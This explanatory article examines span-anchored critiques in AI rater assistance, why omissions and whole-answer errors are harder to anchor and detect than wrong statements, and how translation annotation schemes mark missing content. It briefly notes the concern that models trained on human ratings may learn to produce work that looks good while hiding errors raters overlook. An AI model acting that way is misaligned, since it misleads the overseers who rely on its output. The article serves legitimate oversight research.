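# Critiques tied to quoted passages, and the flaws that have no passage: omissions and whole-answer errors

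## What is a span-anchored critique, and which flaws does it have no place for?

A span-anchored critique is a review of a text or a piece of code in which every comment is attached to a span, which is any continuous passage from a single word to several paragraphs. The reviewer quotes or highlights the span and explains what is wrong with it. Teachers mark essays and programmers review one another's code this way, and AI developers now use the format for models that review other models' answers. It works well for a flaw confined to one passage, but some flaws are not, such as a step the answer leaves out, an instruction it never follows, a contradiction between two distant sentences, or a method that was wrong from the start.

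### Why people who rate AI answers get critiques

Developers need people to rate AI answers because much of what makes an answer good can't be tested automatically. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), paid trainers for ChatGPT usually compare several answers to the same request, and the developer uses their preferences to train the model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater is anyone who evaluates an answer in this way, with or without help.

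Raters came to need help as models became more accurate, because the remaining mistakes grew subtler and a rater who misses them rewards the answer anyway. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) had already raised the concern that models may learn to produce work that looks good to people but has errors they systematically overlook. OpenAI's remedy at the time was to show the evaluator eight AI-written critiques with each summary. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of arrangement "rater assistance". The AI model points out flaws or does part of the rating work, and the human still gives the rating. A critic is an AI model that writes such critiques, and a judge is an AI model that gives the answer a score or verdict itself.

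A span-anchored critique places each remark beside the words it concerns, whereas a plain list gives the remarks on their own, such as "the opening date is wrong", "the second paragraph is vague" or "the costs do not add up". *SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues, 2026), a collection of college essays with their instructors' comments, divides feedback into a target (the aspect, span or idea it addresses) and a comment (the evaluation or suggestion). A remark in a list has to state both, but in an anchored critique the highlighted passage supplies the target, so the note "too vague" is useful beside a sentence and nearly useless on its own. Under this definition, the target can also be an idea, which may not correspond to any passage.

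### The case for anchoring

Anchoring lets a rater go straight to the disputed words in a long answer, without having to guess, for example, which of four dates the critic meant.

It also makes the comment easier to check. Software can confirm that the quoted words occur in the answer, and the rater can then compare the remark with the passage it quotes. The documentation for Anthropic's *Code Review*, a tool in which AI agents examine proposed changes to a program, recommends requiring a file and line citation for any claim about how the code behaves, because inferring behavior from a function's name produces false positives. This is a vendor's advice, given without measurements, but the reasoning is sound because a critic that has to cite evidence is less able to invent a problem.

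Tying a critique to a passage can also make the flaw easier to repair. On the code-hosting site GitHub, reviewers can propose a replacement for a line, and the author can apply it directly from the comment, as GitHub's *Commenting on a pull request* explains. The Carpentries recommends such suggestions in its training page *Reviewing pull-requests*, saying that contributors find them easier to understand and carry out. A later run of Anthropic's tool can close a comment thread once the programmer has fixed the problem. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues similarly argue that a score doesn't tell a student how to revise an essay, and that revision needs localized comments the student can act on.

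Most working review systems also allow unanchored comments, which are about the answer but tied to no span. GitHub has general comments as well as comments on files and lines. The Carpentries tell reviewers to put general remarks in the closing summary, and the instructors in SEFORA wrote overall assessments as well as margin notes. Anthropic's Code Review tool posts one overview comment in addition to its line comments, according to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter format, used by OpenAI's CriticGPT, in which every comment is attached to a quoted section. This strict format is the one to test against different kinds of flaw.

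### A clinic moves its records

Take an invented case. A clinic asks an AI model for a plan to move its 40,000 appointment records from an old computer system to a new one. The clinic writes that the new system opens on Monday 8 June and that staff must hear about the move a week ahead. The old system can export all its records to a file, though the clinic does not mention this. The model produces seven lines:

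1. Hire six temporary workers for the four weeks before the move.
2. Have them type all 40,000 appointment records into the new system, working from the old system's screens.
3. Each evening, have a supervisor add the day's new bookings and check a sample of the entries.
4. Close the old system at 6 p.m. on the last Friday.
5. That evening, install the new system on the reception computers.
6. On Saturday, have reception read the day's appointments from the old system.
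7. Open the new system to all staff on Monday 15 June.

The plan has five flaws. Suppose a critic has found all of them and now has to choose a span for each.

The date in line 7 is easy to critique. The critic highlights "15 June" and writes that it should be 8 June, and the rater needs only one look at the clinic's request to agree. It hardly matters whether the highlight covers the number or the whole line. This flaw is a commission, meaning that the answer contains something wrong. Patient-safety work uses the same word. *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), defines commission as "doing something wrong" and omission as "failing to do the right thing".

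The plan also does not include a backup of the old records, so the clinic may lose them if something goes wrong during the move. The critic has nothing to highlight, because all seven lines could stay as they are and the repair is to add an eighth. This kind of flaw, in which something required is absent, is an omission.

A critic that must quote something can still point out the missing backup by quoting a nearby line. Line 4 is the best candidate, with a comment such as "no backup before this step". This is better than not mentioning the omission, and a patient rater will understand it. But the highlight directs the rater to look for a fault in line 4, which has none, since six o'clock on a Friday is a reasonable time to close a system. A rater in a hurry may mark the comment as mistaken. One who accepts it may conclude that the clinic needs a backup only on Friday evening, although a careful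 planner would also want one before six temporary workers start using the old system. The anchor also makes the possible loss of every record look like a small flaw in one line out of seven.

A critic might attach the comment about the missing staff notice to line 7, which mentions "all staff", but whoever repairs the plan there will tell staff on opening day. The notice should go out a week earlier, on 1 June, while the typing is still going on, so it belongs before line 4. Line 6 is a worse place for the comment, because it would suggest that only reception needs to know. The best evidence for this flaw is a sentence in the clinic's request, which the critic can't quote if the format accepts quotations only from the answer.

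When missing material would explain or qualify one particular statement, a critique can use that statement as its anchor with little harm. For example, one sample comment that Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues print ends with the question "Also, why did he suddenly leave?" The comment could naturally be attached to the sentence in which the man leaves, because the missing explanation belongs there. A missing backup or notice to staff, however, would be a separate item in the plan, so it belongs to no existing line.

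### Missing by what standard?

Any answer leaves out an unlimited number of things, so an omission exists only relative to a request, a source text or a standard. The week's notice to staff is an unmet requirement because the clinic asked for it. Nobody asked for a backup, so it is a missing step only because ordinary good practice in moving data calls for one. The plan also lacks a lunch menu for the temporary workers, but that isn't a flaw because nothing required one.

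Omission is easiest to define in translation, where the reviewer has a source text to check against. Lommel (2014), which describes the MQM error typology, defines it as content that is present in the source but missing from the translation. According to MQM specification text on a W3C mailing list, a reviewer can assess this family of errors only by comparing the two texts. Most AI answers have no source text to compare with. In *Looking for What's Not There*, a column for software testers, Hendrickson says that reviewers must know what to expect before they can notice that it is missing.

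The request itself can leave things out. *Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) separates software omissions into those in coding, design and requirements. If the clinic had forgotten to ask for notice to staff, the plan would match the request, but the receptionists would still arrive on Monday to an unfamiliar screen. Two raters can also disagree about an omission when neither has misread the answer. One may think any such plan should include a backup, while the other expects the clinic's technicians to handle it without being told.

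Errors of commission also depend on a standard. W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines an error as the violation of a rule "according to specifications", and in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* the psychologist James Reason starts from the view that an error is some kind of deviation from an intention or from a suitable route to a goal. The date in line 7 is wrong only because the clinic wrote 8 June. Unlike an omission, though, a wrong date leaves something on the page to compare with the request.

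The two categories can overlap in one answer, or even in one sentence. Under the classification in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), an answer that is both incomplete and incorrect gets both codes. A critic could also describe a wrong date as the absence of the right one. As a rough test, a flaw is an omission if adding text would fix it without changing anything already written.

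### Two spans, or all of them

In line 4, the old system closes on Friday evening, but in line 6, reception reads appointments from it on Saturday. Either line would be fine without the other. This is a distributed error, a flaw that a reader can see only by reading two or more passages together.

The problem now is that there are too many possible spans. The critic can highlight line 4 or line 6 with equal justification, but either choice suggests a particular fix. A comment on line 6 implies that reception should work from something else on Saturday, perhaps a printed list, while a comment on line 4 implies that the old system should stay open for another day. The clinic might prefer either fix, and the critic may have no reason to favour one. Highlighting lines 4 through 6 would cover both halves of the contradiction, but it would also include line 5, which has no error. If the critic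 posts the comment on both lines, a rater who counts comments will count two errors where there is one.

The last flaw is that the plan has people re-enter 40,000 records by hand when the old system can export them to a file. This is a wrong overall approach, a flaw in the method or in the reading of the task, though each passage may be sound on its own terms. Lines 1 to 3 are sensible as a plan for typing. Six people working eight-hour days for four weeks would have to enter a record about every 86 seconds, which is possible, and the supervisor's evening checks are a good precaution. National Academies Press' *Glossary and Acronyms* covers the same case in medicine when it counts the "use of a wrong plan to achieve an aim" as a separate error from the failure to carry out a good plan.

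The critique could arguably be anchored to line 2, where the decision to type appears. But a rater who sees a comment there will think the fault is in that line, and fixing only that line leaves an export file and six temporary workers with nothing to do. The alternative, highlighting the whole plan, is accurate but gives the rater no more information than an unanchored comment would.

A wrong overall approach can also be hard to detect. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, quotes Reason's distinction between a good plan badly carried out and a bad plan carried out exactly. Reason considers the second much harder to detect and notes that people may argue about it even after someone has detected it. The clinic might have a reason to retype its records, for instance, if the old ones are full of misspelled names that the export would copy. A comment on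 the approach has to argue for another method, which takes more room than "should be 8 June". Distributed errors and wrong overall approaches are the two kinds of whole-output error, which a reader can establish only from more than one part of the answer or from all of it.

Now suppose the rater receives a critique with a single comment, about the date, and nothing about the backup. The rater can't tell from the critique why the backup isn't mentioned. The critic may have detected the omission but dropped it because there was no line to quote, in which case a box for general comments would solve the problem. It may have missed the omission, in which case the box would stay empty. Or its training may have favoured other findings, because the people who scored its earlier critiques preferred comments they could confirm at a glance. A critic trained on those scores might leave out the backup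 in any format.

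## Why is a missing item harder to find than a wrong one?

A critic with plenty of room for general comments can still fail to notice that the clinic's plan has no backup. The critic can check the wrong date in line 7, but it has to think of a backup by itself. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for this difference and measures it in language models.

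Models can write the standards used to grade others, such as the answer key for a quiz or the tests for a program. An answer key can accept a bad answer or omit a good one, just as a plan can include a needless step or omit a necessary one.

### A reviewer who is never wrong

Let V be all the items that could appear in a list, R the items that belong there, and D the items in the draft. The wrong inclusions are the items in D but not in R, written D \ R, and the omissions are R \ D.

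Now give the reviewer an unrealistically good tool. It can name any item x and ask whether x belongs in R, and the answer m(x), which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, is always correct. The reviewer has fewer questions than there are items outside the draft, so fewer than |V \ D|. Nobody has told it how many items R contains or what kinds of item R covers. Chen and colleagues' Observation 2 says that under these conditions:

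- For every wrong inclusion x in D \ R, the single question m(x) returns 0 and exposes the error.
- There are two possible versions of the correct list, R₁ and R₂, with R₁ ∩ D = R₂ ∩ D but R₁ \ D ≠ R₂ \ D, for which the reviewer receives exactly the same answers.

The reviewer can find everything in the draft that shouldn't be there, but it can't confirm that the draft is complete. This is because it hasn't examined at least one item outside the draft, and its answers would be the same whether or not that item belonged there.

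The clinic's plan might include five things: a backup, a notice to staff, a trial import, a printed schedule for opening day and a lunch menu. The draft lists only the backup and the lunch menu, and the reviewer has two questions, too few to check all three unlisted items. If it asks about the two listed items, it learns that the backup belongs and the lunch menu doesn't, so it can remove the lunch menu. But any combination of the other three items could still belong, which leaves eight possible correct lists. If it asks about the notice and the trial import instead, it still doesn't know whether the printed schedule belongs, and the lunch menu stays in the plan.

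The reviewer could check everything in this example with five questions, so the argument depends on V being too large to go through, as it is for most real answers. The example is also easy because it names all five candidates. The reviewer of a real plan has to think of a trial import before asking about one, so, as Chen and colleagues put it, the search for an omission is itself a piece of authoring.

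Knowing the correct number of items helps only partly. Suppose the clinic's manager says the finished list should have three items. After striking out the lunch menu, the reviewer has one valid item and knows that two are missing, but three different pairs could complete the list. A hint about content, such as "nothing here concerns the staff", would be more useful because it points almost directly to the notice. But anyone who can give such a hint already knows a lot about the complete list. Chen and colleagues note that neither kind of help is available when someone is still trying to write the list.

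Observation 2 applies equally to people and machines, and it doesn't rule out noticing a gap. An experienced technician might well ask about the backup first, but how often a language model does so has to be measured.

### Planted errors

Chen and colleagues measured this difference using answer keys for word meanings from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. Each of the 240 definitions had a key listing the words that fit, and each key came in three versions: intact, with two wrong words added, and with two right words taken out. A model reviewed the key and listed the words it would remove or add. It got credit only for naming words that had been added or taken out.

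The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an openly available model, caught 71 percent of the wrong words and 10 percent of the missing ones, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The 14-billion version caught 86 and 15 percent, or about 6 to 1. The paper's main claim, that models catch planted inclusions six to seven times as often as planted omissions, rests on these two models. The 72-billion version caught 38 percent of the missing words, which lowered the ratio to 2.3 to 1. But it also proposed more than five needless additions for every intact key, compared with about one for the 14-billion version. A reviewer that suggests more words will find more of the missing ones even if it is no better at telling whether a key is incomplete.

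To allow for this, the researchers ran a stronger reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and compared its catch rate with how often it made the same kind of edit to intact keys. They also gave it an easier task, in which it saw a list of 15 words, a mechanical rule such as "contains a double letter", and a key that was supposed to contain every word that fit the rule.

| Task | Planted flaw | Caught | Same kind of edit on intact keys | Difference in points (95% interval) |
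|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | wrong word added | 94.3% | 64.0% | +30.3 (21.5 to 39.5) |
| Word lists | right word removed | 63.6% | 54.4% | +9.2 (−1.3 to 19.7) |
| Word meanings | wrong word added | 85.8% | 65.4% | +20.4 (13.3 to 27.3) |
| Word meanings | right word removed | 56.9% | 84.2% | −27.3 (−33.7 to −20.8) |

GPT-5.1 named more than half of the missing words, so the ratio of six or seven doesn't apply to its raw catches. But it also raised false alarms, proposing additions to 54 percent of the intact word-list keys and 84 percent of the intact word-meaning keys, so a rater learns little from a proposed addition about whether the key was incomplete.

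The subtraction behind the negative figure in the last row is harsh on omissions. A catch required the exact missing word, which a reviewer adding English words at random would almost never hit, while any needless addition counted as a false alarm. WordNet also lacks some genuine synonyms, so a few of the additions counted as needless were probably correct. The word-list rows are better evidence because a rule decides every case in them.

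Observation 2 can't explain why, in those rows, the reviewer's additions were only weakly related to whether anything was missing. The reviewer could see all 15 words and needed at most 15 checks to establish that a key was complete. Some of the difficulty must therefore come from how the model works through a list, rather than from the size of the search. Chen and colleagues didn't give the reviewer the correct count or a checklist of categories, and they acknowledge that a better-equipped reviewer might narrow the difference.

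Suppose a draft goes through ten rounds of review in which the reviewer only deletes. If the deletions are correct, precision (the share of the draft that belongs there) can only improve. Recall (the share of the correct items that the draft contains) stays the same, because every omission in the first draft is still there after the tenth round. Omissions in the clinic's plan would also remain if a critic commented only on its existing lines and the writer repaired only those lines.

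Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a school-testing system they operated, with 43,227 scored items written by ten models. The key for each fill-in-the-blank question had to list every acceptable answer. A commercial AI evaluator attributed 316 failures to a missing answer in the key and 33 to a wrong one. The system had already put each key through a round of self-criticism, and over successive rounds wrong answers in the keys fell while omissions rose.

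This is weak evidence. The ratio comes from 349 diagnosed errors, not 43,227 items. When the researchers reran the evaluator on the same open-ended questions, it repeated only a quarter of its "fail" verdicts. They treat the ratio as a sign of direction, not a rate. It also can't separate poor reviewing from poor writing, since the models may have made far more omissions than wrong inclusions to begin with.

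### Can the model write the complete list?

If finding an omission requires producing part of the answer, it matters how well models can do that. On the word lists, Chen and colleagues had each model judge one word at a time and, separately, write out all the words that satisfied the rule. They scored both tasks with F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 only when both are perfect. Judging scores rose from 0.60 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.77 for the largest, and listing scores rose from 0.26 to 0.48. The researchers also asked three of these models to write the rule as a short Python function, which scored 0.98 or higher when run on the list. These three models could therefore state the rule almost perfectly but couldn't reliably list the words that satisfied it.

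Those models answered in a single pass. Test-time reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering, removed most of the problem. GPT-5.1's listing score rose from 0.67 to 0.98, which left no measurable gap between listing and judging. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 0.88 to 0.96, with a small gap remaining. The researchers attribute the improvement to the model using the extra steps to test each word against the rule.

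That works only when there is a compact rule to apply. Writing tests for a program is harder because the model has to work out what the program should do from a written description. With reasoning on, Opus 4.8's test suites improved from 0.65 to 0.86 but remained below its judging score, and GPT-5.1's didn't improve at all. No short rule can generate everything a plan for moving patient records needs, so the clinic's case is closer to the test suites than to the double letters. The reasoning runs covered writing lists and tests, not reviewing them, so they don't show whether GPT-5.1 would have reviewed better with reasoning on.

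The test suites failed in a different way from the word keys. On one set of programming problems, suites written by the Qwen2.5 models accepted only 19 to 42 percent of correct programs, mostly because they required wrong outputs or included made-up requirements, not because they lacked tests. The result resembles an omission, since good programs fall outside what the suite accepts. Fixing this takes little effort when a program is known to be correct. Discarding every suite that rejected this program cut wrongful rejections from 58–92 percent to 5 percent or less, although few suites remained. Changing the wrong expected outputs to match the correct program's saved 3 to 11 times as many suites. Asking the model to check its own work without an outside reference didn't help.

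An incomplete key does more damage when it is used as the reward in training, because the model gets no reward for a correct answer that the key lacks. The researchers trained a small model on keys written by another model and compared it with one trained on reference keys. On arithmetic questions, where the written keys contained 93 percent of the acceptable answers, the model trained on them was 1.9 points less accurate. On word meanings, where the written keys contained 51 percent, it was 18.5 points less accurate, though that score depends on WordNet's own incomplete lists. The training process could not reveal in either case that the key was at fault.

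### Comparing two documents

The reviewer of the word-meaning keys had no complete version to compare them with. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of the elements deleted, and the model has to list what is missing. The 4,302 test cases are poems and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a program) with lines missing, and sequences of numbers with individual numbers missing. The two documents and the instructions together average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which is short by current standards.

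Fu and colleagues tested 14 models, including two that they ran both with and without reasoning. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash with reasoning had the best average F1, 71.2 out of 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning scored 69.6, and most of the openly available models scored around 40 or below. No model scored above 40 on pull requests. In a follow-up analysis, the models did worse when fewer lines were missing. This is discouraging because the clinic's plan, like many real answers, lacks only a couple of items.

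As a control, the researchers gave three of the models the opposite task. They inserted foreign lines into poems and pull requests, about as often as they had deleted lines, and asked the models to find the additions. The models scored about 99.5 on poems and between 86 and 97 on pull requests. On deletions in the same two domains they scored an average of 56.9 points lower. (The paper calls this a 56.9 percent drop, but its own tables show that the unit is F1 points.)

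The control isn't an exact reverse of the main task, however, because the inserted lines were about Harry Potter and the prompt told the model so. A reader can pick out a line about Hogwarts in a nineteenth-century poem without seeing the original, but finding a deleted line requires comparing the two texts. Extra lines by the same poet would have made a fairer control. Some of the 56.9 points probably reflect how conspicuous the insertions were.

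### What the markers show about attention

Fu and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism a Transformer uses to draw on its input. Most current language models are Transformers. Attention compares a query, which represents the information being sought, with a "key" computed for each token in the text. A deleted line has no tokens in the edited copy, so it has no keys for the model to attend to.

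To test the idea, they marked each gap with either the words "missing line" or a row of ten underscores. F1 rose by a relative 35.7 percent on average across both markers and three models. The worded marker worked better, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 66.9 to 83.3 and that of Meta's Llama-4-Maverick from 40.2 to 62.1.

We would expect this improvement whether or not the attention hypothesis is true, because the markers make the task easier. They show the model where each gap is, and the number of markers shows how many lines are missing. The model no longer has to compare two long texts. It can look at the lines on either side of a marker and copy whatever stood between them in the original. Markers would also help a human proofreader, whose difficulty could not come from Transformer attention.

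Other results in the same paper suggest that a missing key isn't the whole problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning scored 96 on number sequences but 40 on pull requests, although neither a deleted number nor a deleted line of code leaves a key. Even with the worded marker, the three models scored only 47 to 65 on pull requests. The abstract attributes the poor performance to a "fundamental limitation" of attention, while the discussion offers only an initial hypothesis about at least one aspect of the problem. The evidence supports the more cautious version. A stronger test would put a marker after every line, whether or not anything was missing there, to give the model something to attend to at each gap without revealing where the gaps were. Running the benchmark on a model built without attention would also help.

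The 2025 scores don't show how well current models perform. In June 2026, Gemini-2.5-flash still led the project's own leaderboard, on AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* page. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing AI evaluations, reports a rerun with much higher scores in two domains. Its table, labelled Claude 4 Sonnet (also a 2025 model), gives 98.6 for poems and 100 for number sequences. For pull requests, the score was 23.4 or 44.7, depending on which of two procedures the researchers used to rebuild the experiment. Finding deleted lines of poetry may therefore be close to solved, but it is still unclear how to measure performance on code reliably.

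All these deletions also remove exact text. Fu and colleagues did not test for a missing reasoning step or missing evidence, where there is no exact wording to match, and they warn that a model that can pass their benchmark might still miss such omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines this harder kind of omission in AI-written clinical notes.

### Does finding an omission mean redoing the work?

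*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) makes the strongest claim about the effort needed to find omissions. It examines the rules on AI issued by New York's courts and bar associations, which depend heavily on careful human review. A lawyer can look up a citation and discover that an AI tool invented it. But if the tool has left out a controlping precedent or a material fact, Williams argues, nothing in the document points to the gap, and "the only way to find it is to redo the work". Williams therefore argues that reviewing the document can't satisfy the lawyer's duty, even in principle, but reports no experiment testing this.

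A reader can sometimes find a single omission without drafting the document again. Williams's own example is a New York judge who complained that AI-generated filings ignore controlling decisions of the Appellate Division. The judge presumably noticed because judges there know those decisions. Sometimes the gap is also visible in the document itself. A brief may announce a four-part test and then argue only three parts. One of AbsenceBench's sample sequences begins 117, 125, 129, 133, so a reader can suspect that 121 is missing without seeing the original.

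On establishing that nothing is missing, however, Williams's argument is consistent with Observation 2. If anything, it doesn't go far enough, because even redoing the work may not rule out omissions. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues had models write the same list ten times and pooled the results, which contained at most 55 percent of the acceptable items. Two lawyers with the same training and the same search tool could overlook the same case. An independent second draft would be useful evidence that the first was complete, but it wouldn't be proof.

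A source text can make the search for omissions much easier. Fu and colleagues note that a simple program could solve their whole benchmark in time proportional to the length of the documents. With a summary, the reviewer has to compare meanings and decide which of the missing content mattered, but the source still limits how much they have to search. Williams notes a similar advantage in software that sorts documents for a lawsuit. The collection is fixed, so people can measure what share of the relevant documents the software found.

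Williams's two examples of omissions differ in how hard they are to find. A lawyer can look for a missing material fact by reading the client's file. To look for a missing precedent, the lawyer may have to search the case law again, which is most of the work the tool was supposed to save.

An explicit request can also make omissions easier to find. The clinic stated an opening date and asked for a week's notice to staff, so a reviewer needs only two questions to check those requirements. *Beyond Omission* (2026), which compares AI answers in Bengali and English, derives a set of required information units from each prompt. It treats a unit as critical if its absence alone would create a material risk or defeat the task. The reviewer can then work through a list instead of first having to think of each item that might be missing.

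The backup isn't in the clinic's request, though, so someone who knows about data moves has to add it to the list. This again requires a person to come up with the missing item, but they can do it once and use the same list to check every later plan of that kind.

Even a complete list only lets a reviewer check whether each item is present. *Beyond Omission* found no difference between the two languages when it counted critical omissions, but its measures of coverage and success showed that two of the three models did clearly worse in Bengali. The clinic's plan could have the same problem if it told staff about the move on the morning of 8 June. A reviewer checking for a staff notice would find one, even though it would come a week too late to be useful.

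## How do annotation schemes give missing content a location?

Translation evaluators have had to mark omissions for years, and they have tried putting the mark in several places. Suppose a German clinic's website has the sentence "Die Klinik schließt freitags um zwölf Uhr" (the clinic closes at noon on Fridays), and a machine translates it as "The clinic closes at noon." The translation omits *freitags*, so a patient who reads only the English will think the clinic closes at noon every day.

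The English sentence has an omission but no wrong words. The table shows five ways to mark the omission, with highlights in bold and a caret for a position between two words.

| Place of the mark | The marked sentence | What the annotator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | Die Klinik schließt **freitags** um zwölf Uhr. | A written source |
| "Missing" tag | The clinic closes at noon. **[MISSING]** | Only the knowledge that something is missing |
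| Inserted words | The clinic closes at noon **on Fridays**. | A correction and a place to put it |
| Neighbouring word | The clinic **closes** at noon. | A rule for choosing the neighbour |
| Gap between words | The clinic closes ^ at noon. | An agreed position |

### What a rater learns from each mark

The highlight on *freitags* is a source-side anchor, a mark on the source text or request that shows what the output left out. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) used such anchors in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, where professional translators checked machine-translated test questions in nine languages. The translators marked additions only in the translation and omissions only in the source. Highlighting *freitags* shows a rater exactly what the translation lost, but not where it belongs in the English. Thellmann and colleagues also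 asked for a minimally corrected version of each faulty translation, which shows where the missing content goes.

A critic of AI answers could use the same device by highlighting the request. The clinic's plan for moving its records leaves out the notice to staff, so the critic would mark the sentence in the request that asked for it. The critic couldn't mark the missing backup this way, because the clinic never asked for one.

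In *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), annotators highlight each error in a translation as minor or major and then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. To report an omission, they highlight the word [MISSING], which appears at the end of the passage. One practice item translates "Der Hund ist rausgerannt" (the dog ran outside) as "The walked outside". The annotator has to mark [MISSING] as a major error and lower the score to 5.

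Kocmi and colleagues wanted a method that would also work for audio and video translation, where there may be no written source to highlight. But a rater learns from the highlighted tag only that something is missing, which could be the day, the hour or half the sentence. Their annotators don't label the type of error either, so only the tag distinguishes an omission from a badly translated word.

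The practical reason applies to most AI answers too. A developer could add the same tag to the end of every answer, and a critic that must quote something could quote the tag when commenting on the missing backup. The comment then wouldn't cast doubt on a sound line of the plan. The tag also appears on complete translations, so unlike AbsenceBench's placeholder markers, it doesn't reveal that anything is missing. It might remind annotators to look for omissions, but we can't tell from Kocmi and colleagues' data, because they used the tag in every annotation campaign they ran themselves.

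Inserting the missing words gives a rater the most information. *SiniticMTError* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of marked errors in machine translations into Mandarin, Cantonese, Wu and Hokkien. Its annotators typed the missing content into an editing box, highlighted it, and labeled it as an omission. A rater can see what is missing, where it could go, and how the sentence would read with it added.

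However, the annotator has to write the correction. Liu and colleagues' annotators could look at both the source and a reference translation (a trusted version made in advance), so they rarely had to invent anything. A critic of the clinic's plan would have to write the backup step and choose a line for it. That is more work than writing "no backup", but it would also give the rater something specific to accept or reject.

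### Marking the gap itself

The last two devices in the table are meant to show where the missing words should have been. Word-level quality estimation, in which software judges each word of a translation without a reference, uses gaps. *Towards Fine-Grained Information* (Bao, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes labeling each word "OK" or "BAD" and using a separate gap label to show whether something is missing between two adjacent words. Such a gap has no width because it starts and ends at the same position.

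Grammar-correction data can record missing words in the same way. To correct "She went school", an editor inserts "to" between the second and third words. The record needs only the added text and the position of the insertion, which is both the start and the end of the edit.

This works well because English grammar allows "to" in only one place. But "on Fridays" could correctly go at the beginning of the clinic's sentence, after "closes", or at the end. Two annotators can therefore agree about the omission and still mark different gaps, unless they have a rule or a known correction to follow. A gap label also gives a rater only the position of the missing content, while the source highlight gives only the content itself.

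The missing backup is more like "on Fridays" than like "to", because it could go in more than one place in the plan.

When the complete sentence is available, annotators don't have to choose where to mark an omission. *XQ-MEval* (2026) describes a test set for automatic translation metrics, built by deliberately damaging good translations. OpenAI's GPT-4o deletes a phrase from a reference translation and puts an empty pair of tags where the phrase was.

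When a phrase is deleted, the tags marking the change sometimes enclose a neighbouring word. In a French example from the reviewers' guidelines, the deleted phrase stood between "particulier" and a comma. The comma now attaches to "particulier", so the tags enclose "particulier,". The guidelines allow this in languages that put spaces between words. A reader without the original would probably look for a mistake in "particulier", which was correct. Similarly, deleting the first two words of "On Fridays the clinic closes at noon" changes "the" to "The", so software that compares the two versions might highlight the article.

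### Who agrees with whom?

The choice of device also affects whether two raters appear to agree. Kocmi and colleagues count two highlights as a match if they share even one character. Under that rule, two raters who highlight [MISSING] always match, even when one has noticed the missing day and the other thinks a polite greeting is missing. A similar problem arises when a translation drops two phrases, because raters mark both omissions on the same word.

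A gap has the opposite problem. Thellmann and colleagues compare highlights a and b with an overlap coefficient:

OC(a, b) = |a ∩ b| / min(|a|, |b|)

The overlap coefficient divides the number of characters two highlights share by the length of the shorter one, and the highlights count as a match if the result is at least 0.8. Gap marks have no length, so for two of them both numbers are zero and the coefficient is undefined, even if the marks are in exactly the same place. Gap marks therefore need another matching rule, such as accepting marks within one word of each other.

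Source-side marks don't fit this calculation either, because it uses positions in the translation. Thellmann and colleagues treat a highlight without such a position as unmatched. If a translator and a model both marked *freitags* in the German and nothing in the English, the scoring would count one error the model missed and one it invented. In their comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 agreed best with the professional translators, with an average F1 of 0.55. That figure mainly reflects errors that can be highlighted in the translation, and doesn't measure how well GPT-5.2 finds omissions.

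Inserted words can be compared as text, but people phrase the same correction differently. Thellmann and colleagues' second measure compares the three-character sequences in two highlights and counts them as the same error if their similarity is at least 0.6. Suppose one annotator inserts "on Fridays" and another "every Friday". The first phrase has eight such sequences and the second has ten, with five in common, so the similarity is 2 × 5 / 18, or about 0.56, and the measure would count them as different errors.

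Omissions don't account for all disagreement, though. Kocmi and colleagues asked annotators who used the MQM typology to repeat their work two months later, and only 29 percent of the errors overlapped with one that the same person had marked before. People are also inconsistent about errors they can point to, and these figures don't separate those errors from omissions.

*XQ-MEval* reports much higher agreement, between 96 and 98 percent in the six languages for which it gives a figure. But its reviewers only decided whether to keep errors that GPT-4o had already planted and marked, and didn't choose locations themselves. Their agreement shows that native speakers can recognise a planted error when someone points to it. Liu and colleagues' annotators did have to find omissions and choose where to insert the missing words, but the paper only mentions plans to measure their agreement.

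### What does a missing phrase cost?

A common way to turn marks into a score is to subtract five points for each major error and one for each minor error. The formula uses only the number and severity of the errors, so omitting *freitags* lowers the score by the same amount wherever the annotator marks it. But the marking method can distort the score if it changes the number of errors counted. Two omissions under one tag may count as one error, and an omission marked both in the source and beside the gap may count as two.

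The formula also doesn't account for how much is missing. A translation loses five points for either a dropped word or a dropped paragraph if the annotator marks it as one major error. Kocmi and colleagues avoid relying on the formula by asking raters for a separate overall score, so they can deduct little for a small omission and a lot for a serious one. In one of their examples, a German translation that leaves out the label "PERSON2", which shows who is speaking, still gets 86, while the practice sentence without its dog gets 5.

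In their data, the more omissions annotators marked in a passage, the lower its score tended to be (a correlation of −0.45). The correlation was −0.52 for major errors of any kind and −0.20 for minor errors. So annotators seem to have taken omissions seriously even though they marked them with a tag at the end of the passage. The comparison is loose, because the count of major errors probably includes many of the omissions, and it covers only English to German.

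Counts of omissions also depend on how a project defines an omission. Liu and colleagues' data contain 534 omissions in 2,009 Mandarin sentences and 1,914 in 1,402 Cantonese sentences. During the main round of annotation, the team decided to count missing punctuation marks as omissions, so the Cantonese total can include missing commas as well as missing clauses. The annotations separate minor errors from major ones, which helps, but the number of omissions alone is a poor measure of how much meaning the translations lost.

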